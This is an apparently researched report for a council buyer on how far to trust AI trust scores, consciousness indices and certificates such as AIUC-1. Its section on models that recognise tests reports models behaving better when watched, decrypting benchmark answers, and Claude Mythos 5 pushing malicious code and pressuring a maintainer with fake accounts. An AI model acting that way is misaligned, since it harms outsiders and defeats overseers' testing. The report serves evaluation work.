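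In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems, 50 will fail badly. A certifier uses a test that 60 per cent of those 50 fail and 90 per cent of the other 950 pass. The certifier therefore refuses 30 bad systems and 95 sound ones, and certifies 20 bad systems and 855 sound ones. The rate of bad failures is 2.3 per cent among the 875 certified systems and 24 per cent among the 125 refused.

The certificate is worth having because choosing a certified system, rather than any of the 1,000 at random, cuts a buyer's risk of getting one that fails badly from 5 per cent to about 2.3 per cent. But three-quarters of the refused vendors had a sound product.

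Both rates also depend on how many bad systems there are to begin with. The same test gives very different results in different markets:

| Bad systems per 1,000 | Failure rate if certified | Failure rate if refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| 50 | 2.3% | 24% |
| 200 | 10% | 60% |

On the day of the test, the certifier knows only that it passed 875 systems and refused 125. A certifier that refused 125 systems at random would have the same figures, but about 5 per cent of its certified systems would fail, no better than the rest. Nobody can tell the two certifiers apart until someone counts the failures. The certifier could plant faults in some systems to see how many the test catches, but planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it will in use. Planting faults also does not show how many bad systems are on the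 market.

The 24 per cent is especially hard to observe, because systems that fail the test may never go into use. Buyers or insurers could run a trial period in which they record scores without acting on them, then compare the scores with later incidents. Such a study is possible, because security raters and insurers have compared ratings of companies' computer security with insurance claims.

A clean record is also weak evidence when a certifier has few clients. Suppose a certifier has 40 clients and advertises that none has had a serious failure. Even if the certificate is worthless and each client has a 5 per cent chance of such a failure, there is about a 13 per cent chance that none will have one.

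### Pieces Technologies and its error rates

Even a company with plenty of data can produce an error rate that outsiders have reason to doubt. Dallas-based Pieces Technologies sells AI that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 per cent and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Both limits are the same, so a hospital would have needed to know how "critical" differs from "severe".

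Texas investigated the company and reached a settlement with it in September 2024. In a press release, the Texas Attorney General (2024) called the metrics "likely inaccurate" and said they may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product. The release does not include an error rate measured by the state.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures. It told The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that the press release misrepresented the agreement, which concerned only how the company reported hallucination rates and did not mention the safety of its products. It added that the industry has no common system for classifying such errors in hospital summaries. That is a fair reason for a company to write its own definition of "severe" and to print that definition beside the number.

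Pieces told Healthcare Dive that its system picks summaries at random, a second AI flags any that may contain a severe error, and a physician reviews the flagged ones. If the second AI misses an error, the physician never sees the summary, and the measured rate of severe errors comes out too low unless the company also has people check a sample of the unflagged summaries.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate of severe errors is below one in 100,000, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, enough for such a check. A hospital needed to know how many of those the company had checked, and how.

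The settlement carried no fine and runs for five years, though Pieces can ask to end it after one. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, explains that the company must either disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. A hospital could have asked for the same disclosure or audit before signing a contract.

### What AI raters have published

Raters' public material mostly explains how they calculate a score. RiskRubric's rule on stable repeats and its confidence index are relevant to two of the four tests, but neither shows how large the variation was or how closely the firms agreed. A buyer still has to ask for those figures.

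No public evidence has been found that systems with high scores from Tumeryk, RiskRubric or Credo AI, or with an AIUC-1 certificate, later have fewer incidents. The companies may hold unpublished results, and a buyer should ask for them. The academic studies don't provide this evidence either, because neither Bean and colleagues nor Desai and colleagues examined a commercial trust score. Until a rater produces such evidence, an insurer has no good reason to set a premium by its score alone.

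In *Triangulating Evidence for Machine Consciousness Claims*, Hughes and Nguyen (2026) checked their method for assessing such claims on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 0.803 out of 1 on the behavioural part. They had also predicted how the model would respond to four changes in the test conditions, such as a prompt that encouraged it to exaggerate or play down its own awareness, but none of the predictions held. The model had marked its own answers, which they list as a limitation. They declined to give an overall verdict because they had not run the part of the method that uses human raters.

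A reader who saw only the 0.803 figure would have thought much better of the measurement than its makers did. Commercial raters could publish the same kind of record, with the predictions they wrote down before testing and all the results, including the failures.

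## Judging scores of AI awareness and consciousness

Published numbers that seem to show how aware an AI system is, such as Hughes and Nguyen's 0.803, measure quite different things. Consciousness scores concern subjective experience, meaning whether it feels like anything to be the system. Self-knowledge scores concern what a system can tell about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is unsure of an answer or is being tested. Readiness indices rate how well countries or organisations would cope if an AI turned out to be conscious.

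A chatbot that can detect its own uncertainty about a benefit rule could be useful to a council. Consciousness might not make a chatbot better at explaining housing benefit, but the council might have moral obligations to a conscious one.

### Four published examples

HumanAIOS's *How aware is this system?* is a free questionnaire (ACAT) with five questions on each of six qualities: truthfulness, service, awareness of impact, respect for autonomy, value alignment and humility. Total scores range from 0 to 600. HumanAIOS labels 200 "growing awareness", 400 the "operational target" and 500 "deeply aligned". The questions include whether the AI corrects its mistakes, whether it pushes paid features and whether its maker directs profits towards social good. These are reasonable questions about conduct, but few concern what the system knows about itself and none concern subjective experience.

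An AI system can also rate itself by putting six numbers of its own choosing into a web address. HumanAIOS acknowledges in *A shared measure for AI and the people who build it* that nobody verifies them. Google's Gemini gave itself 560, while HumanAIOS's analysis of its behaviour put it at about 267. HumanAIOS treats the gap as a measure of poor self-awareness, but it may only show that self-ratings are worthless. The project's two pages both report 101 assessments, but one gives an average of 234 and a highest score of 388, while the other gives 293 and 471.

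Bueller's *When will AI become conscious?* does claim to track experience. The website gives major AI systems a "consciousness quotient" every quarter and runs a clock counting down to the first "confirmed awakening event". Matt Goss developed the marking scheme in March 2026 with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It has 122 questions, of which the public tracker uses ten, and it weights four qualities:

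| Quality | Weight |
|---|---|
| "Novel interiority": signs of internal states that arise without prompting | 30% |
| Honesty about the AI's own nature and limits | 25% |
| Going beyond the question, for example out of curiosity | 25% |
| A consistent account of itself through a conversation | 20% |

An awakening requires a quotient of at least 73 in three consecutive quarters. If the quotient is a weighted average, a chatbot with full marks for honesty, curiosity and consistency can reach 73 with only 10 out of 100 for interiority. Most developers would want those first three qualities in any good chatbot. Claude is also one of the judges, so it marks its own answers whenever it is among the systems tested. Subscribers can run a longer version of the test themselves for $9.99 a month.

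Velaru, which makes tools for auditing AI decisions, has an index called *Consciousness Indicator Coverage*. Despite its name, the index grades whether a product keeps records corresponding to 14 scientific indicators of consciousness, not whether the product is conscious. One indicator is recurrence, in which a system feeds the results of its processing back into earlier stages. Velaru's equivalent is a log in which each entry links to the one before.

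In rankings dated 11 August 2026, Velaru put itself first, with 86 out of 100 and an A. It gave Anthropic's welfare programme for Claude 42 and a D, and ordinary application logs 14 and an F. Velaru says plainly that the grades do not mean anything is conscious, but a buyer who sees only the title and the A could easily miss this.

The totals are also wrong. Velaru's 86 comes from meeting 12 of the 14 indicators. The ranking lists Claude as meeting four, but its own item-by-item table shows only one, which by the same rule would give 7 instead of 42. The totals for the other four entries are also higher than the table supports. These errors raise the scores of Velaru's rivals, so they look more like carelessness than bias, but nobody could reproduce the ranking from the published data.

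*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scores 30 countries and the European Union from 0 to 100 on how prepared they are for AI systems that might feel pleasure or suffering. Policy and the readiness of professions such as medicine and law count for 20 per cent each, while institutions, research, public discussion and adaptability count for 15 per cent each. The United Kingdom came first with 49, which is "partially prepared". A country needs 80 to be "well prepared". Rost runs the Harder Problem Project, which developed the index. Language models produced the first scores and reviewers revised them, but no independent raters scored the countries blind.

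Rost acknowledges that the results are unstable. Repeated scoring gave the Netherlands anything from 30.4 to 50.3, enough to move it from 19th place to first if the other scores stay as published. Rost advises readers to rely on the broad bands instead of the ranks, but the Dutch results also fall in two different bands. An official could use the index to see that doctors and lawyers have little guidance on the subject, but it contains no information about any particular AI system.

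These four don't measure self-knowledge in a way that would help the council. *Can awareness be fairly evaluated across artificial systems?* comes closer by proposing tasks that test whether a system can use information about space, time, its own state, its own reliability and the effects of its actions. It requires the results to predict how well a system does its work, so other researchers could check them.

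### What a single number loses

Velaru took its indicators from *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), in which Butlin, Long and colleagues propose a way to assess AI systems using neuroscientific theories of consciousness. An assessor works out which features each of several theories would require in a computer, then checks the system's internal workings for those features. Each finding raises or lowers the assessor's confidence that the system is conscious. The method relies on internal workings because a chatbot can imitate the way conscious people talk. It also assumes that the right computations are enough for consciousness whatever they run on, an assumption that some scientists and philosophers reject.

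Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, writes the adjustment as a formula, where *C* means that the system is conscious and *I* that it has the indicator:

P(*C* | *I*) / P(not *C* | *I*) = P(*C*) / P(not *C*) × P(*I* | *C*) / P(*I* | not *C*)

An assessor who starts with a 1 per cent probability that a system is conscious has odds of 1 to 99. If the system has an indicator that is three times as likely in a conscious system as in an unconscious one, the odds become 3 to 99, a probability of about 2.9 per cent. Another assessor who thinks the theory behind the indicator is false will use a likelihood ratio of 1 and stay at 1 per cent.

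A score of "four out of 14" can justify very different beliefs, depending on whether the four indicators are independent. If they are, and each has a ratio of 3, together they multiply the odds by 81 and raise the first assessor's belief to about 45 per cent. If the four always appear together, they amount to one piece of evidence, and the belief stays at 2.9 per cent.

A count also gives some theories more weight than others. Four of the 14 indicators come from global workspace theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. Only one comes from attention schema theory, which concerns a system's model of its own attention. A system with only the four workspace indicators scores 29 out of 100, the same as a system with only four indicators from other theories, but a supporter of global workspace theory would think the first system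 much more likely to be conscious.

*Sentient AI in robots and agents* recommends publishing a profile of the evidence across theories of consciousness. Hughes and Nguyen's method, TCAS, goes further by giving a range of probabilities for each theory. It combines four kinds of evidence: the system's answers, its internal mechanisms, its response to changed test conditions and ratings from human observers. The observers' impressions may depend on the system's style. TCAS also penalises answers that vary when the question is reworded, which lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's average from 0.889 to 0.803.

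TCAS links its probabilities to actions, from standard deployment below 10 per cent to a "full welfare protocol" above 60. Hughes and Nguyen describe its default starting belief as sceptical, but that belief averages 20 per cent, which is already in the band for enhanced monitoring. A system could therefore fall in that band without any evidence that it is conscious.

### Acting before anyone knows

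The case for such measures is that developers have to decide how to treat AI systems now, and the science may take decades. Mikeda (2026), in *When Should We Protect AI?*, cites an argument that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of consciousness deserves moral consideration if the possible harm is severe. A developer may run millions of copies of a system, so a mistake could be very large. British animal welfare law sets a precedent by requiring officials to consider animals' feelings without first proving that animals have any.

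Mikeda rates five properties separately: experience, good or bad feelings, awareness of one's own thinking, a continuing sense of self, and agency. Each leads to different duties. Replika, an AI companion, reaches the lowest threshold for a continuing self because it remembers earlier conversations, but Mikeda finds no credible evidence that it has feelings. The resulting duties are modest, such as recording relevant design decisions and being open with users about the product's emotional replies. These duties would be worth carrying out even if Replika feels nothing, because many of its users believe it has feelings.

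One argument against scores of AI consciousness is that they cannot be tested for predictive validity, a test that a trust score could pass with enough data. If a rater gives many systems a 20 per cent chance of being conscious, about a fifth of them should turn out to be conscious. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts this way every day, but Koch points out that no AI system's consciousness or lack of it has been independently established. Even an indicator that worked perfectly in humans and animals might not mean the same thing in a computer. Koch still considers indicators useful for organising evidence, but says their numbers depend on the assumptions behind them.

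Asking a system whether it is conscious doesn't help much. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* explains that models learn from text by people who describe their experiences, and that companies then make the models deny being conscious. Either answer could come from this training whether or not the model experiences anything. This problem especially affects Bueller's quotient because it is made up of marks for a model's replies.

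Both arguments can be right. Uncertainty about consciousness can justify cheap precautions, but it can't justify an exact threshold such as 73.

No buyer, insurer or regulator appears to rely on an awareness score, although buyers and insurers do not always publish their criteria. Velaru lists articles of the EU's AI Act as relevant to its index, but that is the vendor's opinion, not a regulator's. The closest known link to policy is a post on a European Commission discussion forum, Digital Intelligence Congress' *From Consciousness Thresholds to Relational Evaluation in AI Governance*, which argues against using consciousness as a threshold. If Marlow put an awareness score in its bid, the council would have no reason to award marks for the score.

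### Models that recognise a test

A model's ability to tell that someone is testing it is one kind of awareness that does matter for every trust score. A model might misbehave in 10 per cent of ordinary runs but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40 per cent of the rater's tests, the rater will measure a failure rate of 6 per cent, but the council will get a rate of 10 per cent in ordinary use.

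Since at least 2025, developers have had trouble interpreting test results when a model's output refers to being tested. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the company withheld full results from tests of blackmail and other extreme conduct. The model's output had often stated that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real situations.

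Recognising a test can also help a model cheat. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model identified a web-search test and decrypted the answers. Snorkel AI's *Adapting Senior SWE-Bench for more benchmark-aware models* (2026) describes restrictions added to a coding test after Claude Fable 5 noticed that a task matched a change in a public project and looked for the original.

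Anthropic now looks inside its models, as well as at what they write, for signs that they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports the company's finding that awareness of a test had influenced a real choice in 43 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, but criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A buyer needs that estimate to correct a score for the effect of test awareness.

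A small experiment suggests how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice, a user of the forum LessWrong, took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The post describes the work as very tentative, and these figures come from a single task.

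The UK government's AI Security Institute ran larger tests after an incident in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios that offered similar temptations.

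Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 0.3 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it respects its limits, in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the drop in attempts comes from better conduct and how much from better detection of tests. A trust score would still show the drop as an enormous improvement in safety. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the reason.

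Even the 2 per cent figure depends on how the researchers looked for recognition. When they asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, the model identified it as an alignment test 45 per cent of the time. A rater who only searches transcripts for the word "test" may miss many cases of recognition.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent. It might be more careful if it believed real people were involved. A rater can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed number of points from every score.

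The institute's replays of the incident also undermine scores based on a model's answers to questions. When asked, Mythos 5 often said that the attack would harm a real person, but it went ahead when the researchers let it continue the task. Marlow's chatbot could give excellent answers about protecting residents' data and then mishandle a case file.

Better tests can reduce the problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built simulations of work inside an AI company, and the four models they tested could not reliably distinguish them from real use. Newer models may be better at telling the difference, so a commercial rater would have to keep checking.

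The council can ask Marlow's rater how often the model recognised the tests and whether this changed the score. The rater could also repeat some tests with a line announcing a benchmark, as peralice did, and treat a large change in the results as a warning. To test routine benefit questions, it could use real ones with the personal details removed, since these look much the same in a test as in daily use. The model is more likely to recognise tests of rare, severe failures, because residents would seldom ask it to leak a thousand case files.

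## Checking what a certificate covers and who stands behind it

Marlow's certificate has no total that the council can recompute. The council needs to know which system the certifier examined and how, and whether anyone outside has checked the certifier. Two certificates that look alike in a bid can differ on all three points.

AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, is useful to examine because its requirements are public. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also insures agents, launched it in 2025. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, reports in *AIUC-1 Explained* that AIUC raised $15 million in a round led by the investor Nat Friedman, with Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann also taking part. According to Fortune (2025), Friedman used to run GitHub, whose customers were wary of its AI coding assistant, and had been looking for an AI insurance start-up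 for a couple of years.

### From scoping to the quarterly retest

AIUC-1's 51 requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate, says they include 130 controls, half mandatory and half optional, depending on what the agent does.

The process starts with scoping, when the vendor and the auditor agree which agent to assess. Sigman, a manager at the audit firm Schellman, writes in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that a vendor with several agents typically starts with the riskiest. The scope also determines which requirements apply.

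The next step is to gather evidence, such as policies, system settings and logs. Accounts differ on who does this. Sigman says AIUC's own team looks for gaps and helps the vendor close them. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, from another audit firm, describes the auditor's staff doing most of this work. The council should ask who did it, because a company that advised on how to close a gap is not well placed to judge whether the fix works.

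AIUC then tests the agent by attacking it. Mindgard says the test library has more than 5,000 scenarios, many of them variations on the same kind of attack. It adds that a voice agent and an agent that runs code have very different weaknesses, so the size of the library matters less than whether the scenarios suit the agent's tools.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, shows how evidence and tests are used together. Its example is the risk that an agent issues a refund without authority. The evidence is the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, the transaction limits and the records of past tool calls. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions or read restricted data. An agent whose settings look sound could still fail the test, for instance if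 the limit applies to each refund and the tester persuades the agent to issue fifty small ones.

After the tests, the auditor sends its report to AIUC, which reviews it and issues the certificate. Sigman says the process typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC also runs the quarterly retests. Mindgard found no published procedure for handling an agent that fails one, so a buyer can't assume that an agent with a nine-month-old certificate passed its latest retest.

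A certified agent may also lack safeguards a buyer would expect. In AIUC's response, human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control. The requirements to flag high-risk outputs for human review and to let users pause or stop the system are optional too. Omitting these safeguards may be sensible for an agent that only answers questions, but the council needs the list of optional requirements the vendor selected.

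### ISO/IEC 42001 and the chain behind it

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and handling of risk. An auditor checks whether the organisation has a system for this and follows it. Sensiba, which audits against both schemes, says the standard "does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards actually work". If Marlow held this certificate, the council would know something about how Marlow decides when to retest its chatbot, but nothing about how the chatbot performs.

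The two certificates cover different things, and a buyer can reasonably want both. Audit firms recommend the combination, though they also sell it. The security executive Lenny Zeltser gives similar advice in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

An accredited ISO certificate depends on several separate organisations. ISO and its sister body, the IEC, publish the standard. A certification body audits the company and issues the certificate, and an accreditor such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) or the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) assesses the certification body.

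The accreditor needs criteria for assessing certifiers. ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for those that certify AI management systems. ISO (2025) says ISO/IEC 42006 is for certifiers and the accreditation bodies that assess them. Its official scope, published by the IEC, covers the certifier's competence, consistency and reliability. A company that isn't a certifier but claims to be "certified to ISO/IEC 42006" has therefore probably misunderstood the standard.

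The earliest accredited certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 started work before ISO/IEC 42006, the AI-specific rules for certifiers, came out in July 2025. Sensiba, which was accredited in May 2025, says ANAB granted its first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in September 2024. A buyer can ask whether the accreditor has since assessed the certifier against ISO/IEC 42006, though the early start doesn't make a certificate bad.

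Accreditation means that UKAS, which had no part in writing the standard or issuing the certificate, has examined how the certifier works. UKAS does not test Marlow's chatbot, however, and Marlow still chooses its certifier.

AIUC accredits the auditors for its own certificate and checks their competence. Sensiba first received provisional accreditation while a witness audit, which the accreditor observes, was under way, and Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation on 4 November. But no outside accreditor oversees AIUC, which also conducts the tests and decides whether to issue the certificate.

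| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | An organisation's system for managing AI | A named AI agent |
| Who writes the requirements | ISO and IEC | AIUC, with advice from outside organisations |
| Who tests the agent | Nobody, as part of this certificate | AIUC |
| Who audits the evidence | A certification body | An audit firm that AIUC has accredited |
| Who issues the certificate | The certification body | AIUC |
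| Who checks the auditor | An accreditation body such as UKAS or ANAB | AIUC |
| Whether a buyer can read the requirements free | No | Yes |

AIUC-1 does better in the last row. arc42's *AIUC-1*, a note on a website about software quality, describes AIUC-1 as the commercial initiative of a single small company. It calls ISO/IEC 42001 "much more 'official'" but points out that the details of that standard are behind a paywall. A council can check an AIUC-1 claim against the standard's text in an afternoon, which partly makes up for the lack of an accreditor.

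An auditor's accreditation for one scheme does not carry over to another. BSI offers AIUC-1 audits and lists accreditation from three bodies, including UKAS, among the reasons to choose it for that work. BSI's page states that those accreditations are for ISO/IEC 42001, but a hurried reader could easily think that UKAS had approved its AIUC-1 audits.

### Zeltser's three questions

Zeltser asks who defines the scope, who chooses the auditor and what AIUC gains from the result.

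AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which agent, tools and data to submit. AIUC has proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board, which is roughly software that pursues a goal set from outside and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. Adopting it in AIUC-1 would help only a little, because a vendor with five agents could still submit the safest. Buyers can address this by reading the scope and being suspicious of one that refers only to "the agent" without naming tools and model versions.

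The vendor also picks its auditor. Zeltser notes that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already damaged the credibility of SOC 2, a widely used report on a vendor's general security controls. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes the same objection to plans for licensed private bodies that would certify the largest AI developers. AIUC offers some protection by running the technical tests itself, so a vendor can seek leniency only from the auditor who reviews its documents.

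Zeltser warns, however, that paperwork alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and harm to society. In the July 2026 release, the vendor must "implement or document" safeguards under both society requirements, which cover cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse such as chemical weapons. The safety requirements are firmer, since three of the twelve call for outside tests at least every three months.

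Zeltser considers incentives the most serious of the three concerns. AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies it certifies. Zeltser cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. A company that earns money when more vendors qualify has a reason to make qualifying easier, and no separate body is in a position to object.

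AIUC's founders reply that insurance creates an opposing incentive. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host has invested in AIUC, co-founder Rajiv Dattani argues that insurers won't want requirements so onerous that nobody buys cover, or so lax that insurers end up paying for failures. He calls this a market mechanism that aligns progress with security. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of any loss AIUC would bear.

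AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board discloses the company's commercial interest in outside assurance and recommends transparency about conflicts of interest, testing methods and limitations. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC-1 because one company tests every certified agent. If AIUC's scenarios miss a type of attack, every certified agent a buyer compares will have the same gap in its testing.

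### How a private framework gains official standing

AIUC-1 has no legal force, but its list of supporters has grown quickly. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it had become the first authorised auditor and described a consortium of more than 60 security chiefs and other security leaders behind the standard. Sensiba later put the figure at more than 250. These people work for companies that buy AI agents, so their involvement is a fair sign that AIUC-1 addresses buyers' concerns, though it doesn't show that any of them has relied on a certificate.

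Besides Schellman, Sensiba lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as AIUC-1 auditors. BSI calls its service "AIUC Agentic AI Certification", but it audits only the vendor's policies, processes and operational controls. A certificate that names a familiar audit firm still depends on AIUC's tests and decision.

In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, partnered with AIUC on a certification that the two describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). This is probably the most important endorsement of AIUC-1 so far, because the AICPA governs SOC 2 and AIUC-1 had no comparable institution behind it. A buyer who receives the combined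 product should ask whether the AICPA supervises AIUC's tests and certificate decisions or only the accountants' part.

Many of these endorsements come from organisations that already had a role in the scheme. Schellman's announcement names the Cloud Security Alliance, the research organisation MITRE and the law firm Orrick as having helped to develop AIUC-1. The alliance displays AIUC-1 certificates in its registry and has republished Schellman's article explaining the scheme. Orrick interviewed AIUC's chief executive in *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025) about how standards and insurance could speed up the adoption of AI. None of this is improper, since new standards need expert help. But a council that counts each name as a separate opinion will overestimate how many outsiders have examined and approved the scheme.

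AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board shows how a private framework can enter an official discussion without being adopted. The board had published draft "sound practices" for financial institutions' use of AI and invited comments. AIUC asked for three amendments. Two would extend independent review of high-risk uses to the performance tests and to evidence that safeguards work. The third would state that certificates held by a provider may inform a bank's checks but don't show that a particular use is properly set up.

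The response says the board should not prescribe any framework and banks should be free to use an equivalent method. Yet its refund example cites AIUC-1 controls by number, an appendix matches AIUC-1 controls to twelve of the board's practices, and the full list of requirements is attached. Accepting the amendments would also help AIUC commercially, since more banks would want someone to assess individual agents.

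AIUC's advice is still sound, because a rating of the model or its provider doesn't cover how a bank has set up the agent. The Financial Stability Board published AIUC's response on its website, but it publishes comments from interested parties without endorsing them. A buyer should therefore give no weight to a vendor's statement that AIUC-1 was "submitted to the Financial Stability Board", even though the statement would be true.

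### A certificate for a different agent

Suppose the council's IT department wants an AI agent to write and fix the software behind its website. Harrow, another fictional company, offers a coding agent. Its bid displays an AIUC-1 badge, but the certificate covers Harrow's customer-support agent, not the coding agent.

Announcements of real certificates can leave the same ambiguity. BlackLine, a software company, says it is the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the AIUC-1 certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). A platform may contain several agents, so a customer would need to see the certificate's scope to know which ones AIUC tested.

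Some of the evidence about Harrow's support agent may be useful to the council. AIUC-1 requires a plan for responding to security breaches, a named person to approve important changes, and checks on the companies that supply the underlying models. If Harrow runs both agents under the same policies, an auditor has already looked at those policies.

The support agent's test results may not apply to a coding agent. A support agent reads customer records and perhaps issues refunds. A coding agent runs programs, handles passwords and changes files, so it can fail in ways that nobody would have tested for in the support agent. The July 2026 release has requirements on secure patterns in generated code and on leaks of passwords and other credentials. The suggested safeguards include checking that a software package exists before the agent adds it to a program. If Harrow's support agent doesn't write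 code, the audit may have skipped the requirement on generated code.

| What the council wants to know | What Harrow's certificate shows | What to ask Harrow for |
|---|---|---|
| Does Harrow have plans for AI failures and control over changes? | Yes, for the support agent | Confirmation that the same plans and approvals cover the coding agent |
| Has an outsider attacked the coding agent in tests? | No | Results from tests of the coding agent, with the tools and permissions it will have |
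| Does the agent write secure code? | Nothing | Evidence on the requirements for generated code and credentials |
| Does a person approve risky actions? | Nothing about the coding agent, and possibly no such control on the support agent | The settings that decide which actions need approval |
| Has the agent changed since the tests? | Nothing after the date of the tests | A list of changes, and the latest quarterly results if the agent is certified |
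| Will the agent be safe in the council's own systems? | Nothing | A trial with the council's permissions and a copy of its code |

The last two rows would matter even if Harrow had certified the coding agent. AIUC lists changes that should lead a bank to reassess an agent, including a new model version, different instructions, additional tools and wider permissions. The council would make at least one of these changes on the first day by giving the agent access to its website. AIUC also says that certification should not be treated as a guarantee of safety, and that the institution using the agent remains accountable.

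Harrow might answer that both agents run on the same certified platform. That could matter for shared protections such as encryption and staff access, if the auditor examined them at platform level. It would not show how the coding agent behaves when a file it has to repair contains a hidden malicious instruction. Unless Harrow can produce a scope that names the coding agent, the council should assess the bid as if it had no AIUC-1 certificate.

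## Who pays the rater, and what credit ratings show about it

Marlow and Harrow each chose and paid the firms that judged their products. AI raters have worked this way for only a few years, too short a time to show how the payments affect their scores. For about half a century, credit raters have charged the companies they rate, and economists have compared many of their ratings with what later happened to the debts.

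A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. On the most familiar scale, AAA is the best grade and D means the borrower has missed payments. Grades of BBB− and above count as "investment grade", and many institutions are not allowed to buy debt rated lower.

### From investors' fees to issuers' fees

*An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2013) traces the credit rating business to 1909, when John Moody began selling investors a manual that graded railroad bonds. The forerunners of Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch followed, and also charged investors. Moody's grades had no legal force, and public information could explain most of them, but investors still responded to them. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when Moody graded a bond lower than its price implied, the bond's yield rose, meaning that investors wanted a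 higher return for holding it.

Around 1970 the raters began to charge issuers, the companies and governments that borrow by selling bonds. Bush explains in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* that investors who hadn't paid could easily get the ratings, for instance by photocopying them. An AI rater that charged buyers would have the same problem. If one council paid for a test of Marlow's chatbot, the neighbouring councils could borrow the report.

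Charging the issuer solved this problem, and everyone could now read the ratings free. But the issuer wanted a high rating, which lowers its borrowing costs, and could take its business to another agency. The fee is small compared with what a better rating can save. In 2008 S&P charged up to 4.25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for most corporate ratings, or up to $212,500 on a $500 million bond. A better rating that cut the bond's interest rate by 10 basis points would save the issuer $500,000 a year.

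### What official approval added

US bank regulators began to use ratings in their rules in 1936. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a list of approved raters, called nationally recognized statistical rating organizations. It used their ratings to decide how much capital brokers had to hold against losses. Other rules tied insurers' capital and pension funds' choice of bonds to ratings.

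The SEC's list of approved credit rating firms began with Moody's, S&P and Fitch. The SEC added only four more firms over the next 25 years, and mergers reduced the list to the original three by the end of 2000, according to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. The SEC published no criteria for getting onto the list.

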